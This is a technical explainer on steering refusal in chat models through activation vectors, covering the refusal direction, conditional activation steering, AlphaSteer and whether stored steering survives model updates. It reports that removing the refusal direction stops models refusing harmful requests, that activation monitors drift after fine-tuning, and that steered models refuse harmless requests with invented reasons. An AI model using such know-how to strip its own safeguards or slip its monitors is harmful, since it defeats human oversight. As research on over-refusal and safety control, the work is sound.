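# Steering refusal in language models through the refusal direction, and whether it survives changes to the model

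## The refusal direction and how steering uses it

Refusal is a chat model (a language model trained to converse with users) declining a request. Activation steering changes how often a model refuses by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights, the parameters that training sets. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that in many chat models a single direction, the refusal direction, separates the internal states behind refusals from those behind answers. Most work on steering refusal builds on this finding. But developers keep training their models, and the direction in one version may not fit the next.

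### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first pretrain a base model on a very large body of text. The base model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Post-training then turns it into a chat model, an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a substantial round of post-training after pretraining, meant to make the model an assistant with the values the company has written down for it. Models learn to refuse during post-training. Arditi and colleagues report that base models do not refuse harmful requests, while the chat models in their study refused nearly all of them.

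*Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how models treat requests to get around unjust rules, credits safety training with making leading models reliably decline to help with weapons or fraud. The same training also makes them refuse harmless requests that look similar. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill".

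Researchers measure over-refusal with collections of prompts that look unsafe but are safe. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes the two best known, XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts, and its makers traced many false refusals to models reacting to individual words. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten categories.

Over-refusal rates depend heavily on the model and the subject. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six production models on prompts from ten public test sets in August 2026 and found that the models now answer nearly everything in the older over-refusal sets. But in *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology research prompts 91.7% of the time (12 prompts, five tries each), while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the time on the whole set, including borderline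 prompts. Framing the prompts differently raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

Some of what users experience as refusal comes from outside the model. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for the model behind Fable 5 in the areas its usage policy covers. But Fable 5 also runs behind classifiers, which are separate programs that detect topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier detects one of these topics, the company's apps send the request to an older model. Steering the refusal direction doesn't affect these classifiers.

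A developer can change a model's refusal rate by retraining it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) does this with two reward models on harmless prompts. One scores how helpful the answer is, the other scores whether the model avoided refusing, and training raises the average of the two scores. Each further change to the refusal rate requires another training run, which may also change other behaviour. With steering, the developer keeps the same weights, adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs, and adjusts the vector's strength. A service for toxicologists and a homework helper could share one set of weights and use different strengths.

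### Why a concept can appear as a direction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard account of how layers pass activations along. Each layer reads a running activation, which the paper calls the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Adding a vector from outside is a crude intervention, but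 it has a chance of working because the vector enters the stream as a layer's own output would, and every later layer reads it along with the rest.

Elhage and colleagues also observe that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the layers to match, and get the same model behaviour. So there is no special reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 212th number in the list, to have a meaning, and directions, which combine many coordinates, are better candidates.

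The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models do store concepts as directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as a sum,

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

where h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept present in the text. On this picture an activation lies more or less far along thousands of directions at once, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it. Subtraction then isolates a concept, because whatever two texts share cancels out. The stock example, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, is that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen": both differences leave gender.

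Developers don't design models to represent concepts linearly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, cites an argument that linear concepts result from using gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the weights, to train a model to predict the next token. The hypothesis that concepts are linear is still an approximation. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that a model must represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Steering along one direction therefore also slightly affects concepts that nobody meant to change.

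### Difference in means and steering by addition

The usual way to find the refusal direction is to run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations in each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

Averaging over many prompts cancels out their individual topics and leaves the systematic differences between the two sets. In a chat model, these should include the difference between being about to refuse and being about to answer. The vector r has both a direction and a length, which is the distance between the two averages.

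Steering by addition uses r as the steering vector:

h′ = h + αr.

Here h is the activation before steering, h′ is the activation after it, and α is the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards refusal and a negative α pushes it away. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies a version that adds the vector at every token position, including the tokens the model generates.

Suppose a toy model's activations each have only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 4), and two harmless prompts give (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means is r = (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3), which has length √(16 + 9) = 5. We find how far an activation lies along the refusal direction by multiplying its entries by those of r, adding the products and dividing by the length of r. The harmful mean lies at (5×4 + 4×3)/5 = 6.4 and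 the harmless mean at (1×4 + 1×3)/5 = 1.4.

Now a new harmless prompt arrives with activation (1, 2). Steering moves it as follows.

| Strength α | Steered activation | Position along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| 0 | (1, 2) | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | (3, 3.5) | 4.5 |
| 1 | (5, 5) | 7.0 |

The halfway point between the two means is 3.9. If the toy model refuses everything above that point, a strength of 0.5 is enough to make it refuse this harmless prompt. A strength of −0.5 moves the prompt, which the model would not have refused anyway, to a value of −0.5. This is well below both harmless prompts (1.2 and 1.6) and outside the range where the model's activations normally fall.

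Comparing two directions takes one more tool, cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Suppose further training changes the toy model's measured refusal direction from (4, 3) to (0, 5). The cosine similarity between the two is 15/25 = 0.6. Adding the old vector at strength 1 now moves an activation only 3 units along the refusal direction, down from 5, and also moves it 4 units sideways, where other concepts are represented. Raising α to 5/3 restores the 5 units but increases the sideways movement to 6.7 units.

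In real models, a cosine similarity of 0.6 would still indicate a close relationship, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Meta's Llama 3 8B, typically have a cosine similarity within two or three hundredths of zero. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a vector can keep its direction and still need a new strength. It also doesn't measure what later layers do with the direction, and those layers may have changed too. Determining whether steering works therefore requires measuring the refusal rate under steering.

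### What Arditi and colleagues found

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer and every token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, because the model has processed the whole request by then. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

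To choose among the candidates, they used 32 more prompts of each sort and a quick score, the log-odds that the model's first word is one that typically opens its refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Adding a candidate had to bring the score above zero on harmless prompts. The candidate also had to play only a small role in how the model normally handles harmless prompts, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a vector from the last few might only make the word "I" more likely. Among the candidates that passed, they chose the one that refusal of harmful prompts depended on most.

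The layer and token position that gave the best refusal vector varied between models, as did the vector itself. The best vector came from layer 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. In most models it came from the last token before the reply, but in both Llama 3 models and Yi 6B it came from four tokens earlier.

Arditi and colleagues then added each model's vector, at strength 1 and at the layer it was taken from, while the model answered 100 harmless instructions. Steering made the models refuse even plainly harmless requests, which they seldom refused otherwise. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous because yoga poses strain the body. Asked for a list of present continuous verbs, it called the request illegal and unethical. The replies were fluent, with made-up reasons that fit each request. When the researchers removed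 the direction instead, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

The strength of the effect varied more than these examples suggest. On the harmless selection prompts, adding the vector brought Llama 3 8B to an average score of 7.68, which corresponds to a probability of refusal above 99.9%. Llama 3 70B reached only 0.13, which corresponds to a probability close to 50%. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that the effect of steering by addition varied, with large increases in refusal in Llama models, moderate ones in Qwen, and smaller ones in Gemma. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) repeated the extraction on Llama 3 8B and noted that practitioners usually apply refusal steering at low strength to all tokens of the request and the reply.

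Steering also worsens the model's performance on harmless prompts, the ones a developer least wants to disturb. When Arditi and colleagues pushed Llama 3 8B away from refusal on every prompt, its loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) on its own normal replies to harmless requests rose from 0.195 to 0.441. Their explanation is that harmless activations already lie at the low end of the refusal direction, as in the bottom-left corner of the toy example, and the push takes them out of the familiar range. Applying a single vector at a fixed strength to every prompt is therefore a poor fit for over-refusal, where the aim is to change the answers to only some prompts.

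The refusal direction may not represent refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues use the name as a functional description and allow that the direction might represent harm or danger. One of their experiments gives some support to this reading. They took the direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models, which do not refuse. Harmful prompts still produced activations with high cosine similarity to the direction, while harmless prompts did not. Post-training therefore probably connected refusal to a direction that pretraining had already formed.

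They also present the work as an existence proof and warn that it may not carry over to larger or proprietary models. All 13 models date from 2023 and 2024. More recent work supports the core result within limits. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction worked nearly as well as sets of two, three or five. They also tested refusals that occur because an instruction tells the model to refuse everything. For these, they used directions from a contrast between refusing and affirmative replies, but even five together did not give reliable control. Trying to suppress these refusals failed in Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent. This is modest evidence, from two small models and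 50 test prompts per condition, but it is a good reason to read "refusal direction" as "direction for safety refusals". Whether even safety refusals have a single direction is disputed, and several studies, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), report more than one.

### Three questions about a changed model

A steering method produces a vector, the layer and token positions at which to apply it, a strength, and in some methods a threshold or a list of features. A stored intervention is the full set of these, fixed on one version of a model and reused on a later version. A recomputed intervention is the result of running the same method again on the changed model, with new activations and therefore a new vector.

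Anyone who ships a model update without changing the steering code is assuming that the stored intervention still works. In the toy example this was partly true, since the old vector still pushed towards refusal, but more weakly and with more side effects.

If a recomputed intervention works where the stored one failed, the developer has to do little more than recompute it after changing the model. This is little work for the difference in means, which requires 320 prompts in all and, according to Arditi and colleagues, about an hour of computing to select the direction in their largest models.

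A refusal vector recomputed for a changed model can fail because of a problem in how it was computed. For instance, the procedure may read activations at a token where it is not yet determined whether the changed model will refuse, and reading them elsewhere may fix this. The vector can also fail because refusal no longer depends on any one direction. In that case, adding a single vector will not work, whatever the choice of prompts, layer or strength.

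Experiments often answer only one of these questions, and the result is easily mistaken for an answer to another. When a stored vector stops working, a developer still doesn't know whether a newly computed one would work. Papers that recompute the vector for every model they test don't show whether an older vector would still work.

Four kinds of change matter here.

- Post-training turns a base model into a chat model. Developers have several methods for it, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) examines how the choice among them affects refusal and the robustness of steering.
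- Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, often for a purpose that has nothing to do with safety. It can cause drift, a change in the refusal direction that researchers usually measure by cosine similarity with the original.
- Retraining of refusals sets out to alter how the model refuses, for example so that refusal no longer hangs on one direction.
- Added reasoning means training a model to write out a chain of thought before it answers, which puts a long stretch of the model's own text between the request and the reply. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tests steering with the original chain of thought left in place, with a new one that the model writes under steering, and with none.

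## Conditional activation steering: refusing only when the prompt matches a category

Steering by addition treats every prompt alike, so it makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. One of their test models, Hermes 2 Pro, is a community fine-tune of Llama 3 8B that refused only 19.3% of harmful prompts and 1.0% of harmless ones. Adding a refusal vector to every prompt raised those rates to 98.0% and 91.8%.

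Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), adds a test. While the model processes the prompt, CAST compares its activation with a condition vector, which represents a category such as harmful requests or legal questions. If the prompt seems to belong to the category, CAST adds the refusal vector. In symbols,

h′ = h + f · αv,

where v is the steering vector and f is 1 if the prompt passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. When f is 0, CAST adds nothing, so the model replies exactly as it would have done without steering. Plain steering at a lower strength can't offer that.

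### Extracting the two vectors

CAST needs a steering vector for refusal, which Lee and colleagues call a behaviour vector, and a condition vector for the category. They compute each vector from a different set of contrast pairs.

Conditional activation steering (CAST) builds its steering vector from 100 instructions in Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, each combined with 100 typical openings of a refusal and 100 typical openings of an answer. This gives 10,000 pairs, such as "Explain dark matter" followed by "Sorry I can't" or by "Sure! Let me". The method records activations only over the opening words of the reply. Both halves of a pair contain the same instruction, so its topic cancels out, leaving the difference between starting to refuse and starting to answer. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, so their vector may mix refusal with harm.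 The CAST vector should contain less of the harm component.

The pairs for the condition vector contain prompts without replies. Lee and colleagues had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of the 45 categories in Sorry-Bench (a test set of requests that models should refuse), and paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. They averaged the activations over all tokens in each prompt.

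The remaining steps are the same for both vectors. At each layer, Lee and colleagues subtract the mean of all the examples from each one. They then compute the first principal component, the direction along which the centred examples vary most. If the contrast is the biggest difference among the examples, this direction runs from one group to the other.

The toy model from the previous section shows how the first principal component compares with the difference in means. Its harmful activations were (4, 5) and (6, 3), and its harmless ones were (0, 2) and (2, 0), so the overall mean is (3, 2.5). Subtracting that mean from each activation gives (1, 2.5), (3, 0.5), (−3, −0.5) and (−1, −2.5). The first principal component of these four points is about (0.84, 0.55). The difference in means, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, 0.6), which is less than 4 degrees away.

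The two methods don't always agree this well, because the principal component ignores which group each example came from. If the prompts differ more in length than in harmfulness, the component may reflect length instead. Lee and colleagues warn that length can affect averages over whole prompts, and suggest using only the last token for long prompts.

### The similarity test and the grid search

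To test a prompt, CAST first computes the projection of its activation h onto the condition vector c, which is the part of h that lies along c:

proj = ((h · c) / (c · c)) c.

It then takes the cosine similarity between h and this projection. This is a roundabout way of computing something simple. The product h · proj equals (h · c)² / |c|², and the length of the projection is |h · c| / |c|. Dividing the product by the two lengths gives

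cos(h, proj) = |h · c| / (|h| |c|) = |cos(h, c)|.

The score is the absolute cosine between the activation and the condition vector c. It runs from 0 to 1, and an activation pointing along c scores the same as one pointing the opposite way. This suits principal components, whose sign is arbitrary.

The equality holds before Lee and colleagues pass each entry of the projection through tanh, a function that leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones to between −1 and 1. They say this step makes the method more predictable. If the entries are small, the score stays close to the absolute cosine. Otherwise it also depends on the length of the activation, which does not affect the cosine.

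CAST decides whether a prompt matches the category by comparing its score with a threshold. Harmful prompts score above the threshold in some models and below it in others, probably because Lee and colleagues subtract the mean activation when they extract the condition vector c but not when they test a prompt. The mean may lie partly along c, on the side away from the harmful prompts. In that case, harmful prompts are closer to zero along c than harmless ones and get lower scores.

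A grid search tries each layer in the first half of the model with a range of thresholds and both comparison signs, and keeps the combination with the highest F1 score. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that belong to the category with the share of the category's prompts that get flagged. Lee and colleagues choose the layers and strength for the steering vector by hand. They report that most of their experiments take under an hour to reproduce, and that most of that time is spent on the grid search.

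CAST checks the prompt only once, when the model first reads it. If the prompt matches the category, CAST adds the steering vector for every token of the reply. An innocent-looking prompt that leads to a harmful reply therefore never triggers steering.

### How narrow the margin is

For harmful prompts in Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected layer 7 and a rule to steer when the score is below 0.048. A cosine of 0.048 corresponds to an angle of 87.25 degrees, nearly a right angle. If a prompt's activation is at 88 degrees to the condition vector, its score is 0.035, so CAST steers and the model refuses. If the angle were 1.5 degrees smaller, the score would be 0.061 and CAST would not steer.

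This example illustrates how sensitive the rule is. It leaves out the tanh step, and nobody has measured such a failure. But the scores in real use are just as close together. In *CAST*, a demonstration by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, Hermes 2 Pro refuses legal questions when the layer 7 score is below 0.038. Four legal prompts scored between 0.030 and 0.035, and four unrelated ones, about cats, a dog and a T-shirt, scored between 0.039 and 0.042. If we read the scores as plain cosines, about a quarter of a degree separates the two groups.

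The rule classified all eight prompts correctly. The model's replies to the four unrelated prompts matched its unsteered replies, whereas plain steering had turned the cat dialogue into "I am a bot, but I can't ask you to do that." However, the rule's F1 score in the search was 0.829, so it makes a fair number of mistakes on a larger set of prompts.

No threshold works for all models. Lee and colleagues found that useful values for Hermes 2 Pro lie between 0 and 0.1, while Zephyr needs 0.4 to 0.6 for the harmfulness condition. They describe the method as highly sensitive to these settings.

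### Does it work?

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, none of which they had used for fitting. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Model | No steering | Refusal vector on every prompt | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
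| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |

CAST keeps most of the extra refusals on harmful prompts and nearly eliminates the extra refusals on harmless ones. Its worst side effect was in Zephyr, where refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.2% to 6.8%. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, whose maker trained it to refuse, declined 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

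NeuralDaredevil's maker deliberately removed its refusals and then trained it further. A vector computed on the altered model still brought refusal back, so the later layers must still respond to such a vector. This supports recomputing the vector after a model is changed, though the evidence comes from a single model.

There are two reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The harmless prompts are easy because they come from the same collection as the harmless half of the contrast pairs, and almost none of them resembles a harmful request. Lee and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any word from a list that includes "illegal", "harmful" and "violence", so a reply that helps with a crime but mentions that it is illegal would count as a refusal.

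Other researchers have since tried CAST on newer models, with mixed results. *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares it with their own method, which edits the weights, on six Llama and Gemma models and five categories of prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST refused 81.8% of crime prompts and 1.8% of harmless ones, which matches the best results in the original paper. On Llama 3.2 1B, it refused 65.4% of crime prompts and 48.6% of harmless ones. Steering without a condition gave exactly the same figures, so every prompt evidently met CAST's condition. On Llama 3.2 3B, CAST refused 9.8% of sexual prompts and 0.6% of harmless ones. The unsteered model also refused 0.6% of harmless prompts, so probably almost no prompts met the condition in this case.

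*AlphaSteer* (2025), which introduces a rival method that uses a steering matrix instead of a yes-or-no test, reports that CAST scored 0% on two sets of maths problems with all three models compared. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B solved 45% of one set and 81% of the other. *AlphaSteer*'s explanation is that CAST's rule classed the maths problems as malicious, so the models refused them. The same Llama model under CAST still answered 90.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, against 92.4% without steering, so the usual check for over-refusal would have missed the problem. Maths problems resemble neither Sorry-Bench nor most of Alpaca, but a single threshold still has to class them as malicious or not.

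Both papers promote competing methods, so they had little reason to tune CAST very carefully. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, had no method of their own to promote. They collected harmful prompts that each model had answered, then generated 19 close variants of each prompt that were still harmful and ten harmless ones that reused either its structure or its key words. Percentages before and after CAST were as follows.

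| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 → 82.5 | 98.6 → 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 → 67.5 | 99.2 → 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 → 81.5 | 97.1 → 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 58.5 | 98.8 → 76.8 |

The gains are real, but on Llama 3.1 8B the steered model refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. This is far worse than the 2% to 7% in the original test, probably mostly because the prompts were harder. Llama's mistakes were mostly on harmless requests with the same structure as a harmful one, while Gemma's were mostly on those with similar wording.

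Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 0.07 points under CAST. MMLU includes maths, so the total failure in *AlphaSteer* probably came from how that particular rule was fitted, not from the method itself. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that adding CAST's test improved the trade-off between effect and side effects for refusal, although some side effects remained. The test made results worse for steering against bias.

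### Combining rules

A developer may want a condition narrower than "harmful". To build such conditions, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of 1,300 Alpaca prompts to fit five topics: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" for legal opinions and "Write three actions for a heist" for crime planning. For each topic, they used 700 prompts as positive examples and 3,500 from the other topics and the original Alpaca set as negative ones. Sentence structure stays much the same across topics, so the condition vector has to distinguish prompts by subject matter.

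These conditions can be combined with OR. A rule such as "if hate speech or legal opinion, then refuse" runs two tests, each with its own vector, layer and threshold, and steers the model if the prompt meets either condition. Lee and colleagues added refusal of legal and health questions to Llama 3.1 8B, which already refused crime planning and hate speech, and the model kept answering ordinary questions. Each added test can wrongly flag more ordinary prompts, so four tests that each wrongly flag 2% may together flag up to 8%.

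Reversing the comparison sign makes CAST steer on exactly the prompts it previously left alone, so a developer can restrict a model to one domain. A health assistant needs only one condition vector, for health questions, and the rule "if not health, then refuse". The developer doesn't have to list every other topic. Lee and colleagues tested restricted models on four topics they had not used in training (gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware), and the models refused these as well.

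A model that CAST limited to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one limited to legal opinions. Lee and colleagues used a separate text-comparison model to measure how much each topic's prompts differed in meaning from the rest, and found that restriction worked better for more distinct topics. Legal questions overlap with crime, health and money, so no threshold separates them cleanly. In most categories, CAST still did better than instructing the model to stick to one subject.

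The direction of the threshold comparison is also easy to get wrong. In the reference code, IBM's *CAST*, the setting "larger" means that the threshold is larger than the score, so the code steers when the score is below the threshold. If a developer assumes the opposite, the model will refuse every prompt except those in the category it was supposed to refuse.

Lee and colleagues also tried combining rules that add refusal with rules that suppress it in the same model, and found that this generally weakened the refusals they were trying to add. When a prompt matches both kinds of rule, the steering vector is both added and subtracted, and the two changes partly cancel. This conflict doesn't arise when every rule adds refusal.

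### What CAST stores, and what an update could break

A CAST rule consists of more parts than a plain refusal vector, and they depend on different things in the model.

| Stored part | Setting for harmful prompts in Hermes 2 Pro | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | one per layer, 4,096 numbers each | how the model represents refusal |
| Steering layers and strength | layers 15 and 17–24, strength 1.7 | how strongly later layers respond to the steering vectors |
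| Condition vectors | one per layer, 4,096 numbers each | how the model represents the category |
| Condition layer | layer 7 | where the category is easiest to tell apart |
| Threshold and sign | steer below 0.048 | how prompts in the category score compared with others |

Training that changes how a model refuses could invalidate the steering vectors and the layers and strength chosen for them. The condition settings depend on the model's ability to recognize topics, which it needs whether or not it refuses anything. For a topic such as law, I see no obvious reason why retraining refusals would disturb these settings much. Settings for a "harmful" condition are more exposed, because the model's own refusals respond to harm, and training on refusals may well change how the model represents it.

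If a change to the model made the steering vector outdated, CAST would still pick out the right prompts, but the model would answer some of them anyway. If the condition were outdated instead, CAST would steer the wrong prompts, all of them, or none, as in the failures that Kasliwal and colleagues found. IBM's code prints each prompt's similarity score, so a developer could tell which part was outdated by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and comparing the scores.

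Nobody appears to have published a test of a stored CAST rule on an updated model. Lee and colleagues fitted the settings separately for each model, and researchers did the same in the later comparisons. The IBM demonstration loads stored vectors, but into the same version of Hermes 2 Pro they came from.

The settings Lee and colleagues list for two related models hint at which parts might carry over. Hermes 2 Pro is built on Llama 3 8B, and Llama 3.1 8B is Meta's next release in the same series.

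| Category | Hermes 2 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | layer 7, above 0.037 | layer 5, above 0.034 |
| Legal opinions | layer 4, below 0.021 | layer 4, below 0.03 |
| Hate speech | layer 7, above 0.029 | layer 7, above 0.013 |
| Crime planning | layer 3, below 0.024 | layer 3, below 0.03 |
| Health advice | layer 4, above 0.014 | layer 3, above 0.012 |

The comparison sign is the same in all five categories, and the layer is the same in three. The thresholds all differ. For hate speech, the old threshold is 0.029 and the one for Llama 3.1 is 0.013, so keeping the old one on Llama 3.1 would miss every hate-speech prompt that scores between them, even with a new condition vector. The layer may not be very stable either, since the demonstration tests for legal questions at layer 7 of Hermes 2 Pro, while the paper used layer 4 of the same model.

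More direct evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property of the prompt or reply from a model's activations. A condition vector with a threshold is a simple probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes that were kept fixed while the model was fine-tuned. Their accuracy fell, but retraining them on the updated model recovered most of the loss. The model still distinguished the categories, though along a somewhat different direction. Fine-tuning aimed at privacy hurt the probes for private information most, while safety fine-tuning left the probes for refusal comparatively stable.

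*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that ordinary probes lost accuracy after small rounds of refusal training. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, caused no comparable drop.

If condition vectors behave like these probes, a stored one will become less accurate after fine-tuning and a recomputed one will work again. CAST may be more fragile than a trained probe because its scores are so close together, but nobody has measured this. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) recommends rechecking steering built into the weights whenever the model is trained further. The same advice makes sense for CAST. Developers can refit its condition by recording activations on the same contrast pairs and rerunning the grid search.

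## AlphaSteer: a steering matrix built to leave harmless prompts alone

CAST makes one yes-or-no decision per prompt, so a harmless prompt on the wrong side of the threshold gets the full push towards refusal. *AlphaSteer* replaces the test and the fixed vector with a matrix, so that the size of the push depends on the prompt. In symbols,

h′ = h + αΔh,

where Δ is a square matrix with one row and one column for each number in the activation. Δ should turn harmless activations into zero and harmful ones into the refusal vector r.

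AlphaSteer computes r as the difference in means between harmful prompts the model refused and harmful prompts it answered. Because both groups are harmful, the effect of harmfulness largely cancels out. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) build their refusal vector the same way in *ALTSTEER* for this reason. This method requires a model that still answers some harmful prompts. Canesse and colleagues used 1,200 refused prompts and 300 answered ones when they reimplemented AlphaSteer for their benchmark.

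### The null space of harmless activations

Suppose we record the activation at the last token of many harmless prompts and make these activations the columns of a matrix H_b. The null space of the harmless activations (strictly, the left null space of H_b) is the set of vectors at right angles to every column. If each row of Δ lies in that set, then ΔH_b = 0, so steering adds nothing to the sampled activations. It also adds nothing to any weighted sum of them, because Δ maps each term to zero.

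To find the null space, AlphaSteer multiplies H_b by its transpose. The product H_bH_bᵀ has the same null space and a fixed size, 4,096 by 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, however many prompts are used. Its eigenvectors are directions at right angles to one another. Each direction's eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the harmless activations along it, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no sampled activation has any component in that direction.

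Let Û be the matrix whose columns are the directions with zero eigenvalues. The projector is

P = ÛÛᵀ,

and multiplying an activation by P keeps only the part that lies along those directions. AlphaSteer then requires Δ to have the form Δ̃P. P first strips out everything the harmless prompts have in common with the new prompt, and Δ̃ acts on what is left.

Real harmless activations usually have some component in every direction, particularly when there are more samples than dimensions. AlphaSteer therefore keeps the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, even if these aren't zero. The paper's setting keeps 60% of all directions, or about 2,460 of the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, so it may slightly steer even the harmless prompts in the sample. Keeping more directions makes it easier to distinguish harmful prompts, but also lets through more of the harmless activations.

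### Sending harmful activations to the refusal vector

The next step is to choose Δ̃. Let the columns of H_m be the activations of harmful prompts, and let R be a matrix with r repeated once for each of them. AlphaSteer picks the Δ̃ that minimises

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + β‖Δ̃P‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The first term is small when harmful activations come out close to r. The second penalises large entries in the matrix, which discourages a fit that depends on tiny quirks of the sample. The paper sets the weight β to 10. Its main text prints the objective without the squares, but the proof in its appendix uses them, and the solution below requires them:

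Δ̃ = R H_mᵀ Pᵀ (P H_m H_mᵀ Pᵀ + βPPᵀ)⁺.

The raised plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix along the directions where that is possible. Once the activations are recorded, each layer takes one calculation, with no training loop.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, activations have two entries. All harmless activations lie along (1, 0), and the only harmful one is (1, 2). The refusal vector is r = (−1, 1).

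Only the direction (0, 1) is at right angles to the harmless activations, so P sets the first entry to zero and keeps the second, which turns (1, 2) into (0, 2). If we ignore the penalty for now, Δ must send (0, 2) to (−1, 1). The matrix with rows (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5) does this.

| Activation | Push Δh | Multiple of r |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), harmless | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 2), harmful | (−1, 1) | 1 |
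| (3, 0.6), harmless after further training | (−0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| (1, 4) | (−2, 2) | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

The third row shows what could happen if later training moved a harmless activation from (3, 0) to (3, 0.6). The stored matrix would then add 30% of the refusal vector to this harmless prompt's activation, even though the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is 0.98, which would normally count as almost no change.

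The last two rows follow from the method being linear. The push has no maximum size, so an unusual prompt can get twice the refusal vector, and an activation on the opposite side gets pushed away from refusal. The null-space constraint doesn't rule out such cases, but experiments would have to show whether real prompts often produce them.

The penalty shrinks the push most when there are few harmful examples. With β = 10 and one harmful example, the push on (1, 2) would be 4/14 of r, or 29%. With 1,000 examples like it, the push would be 4,000/4,010 of r, or 99.8%.

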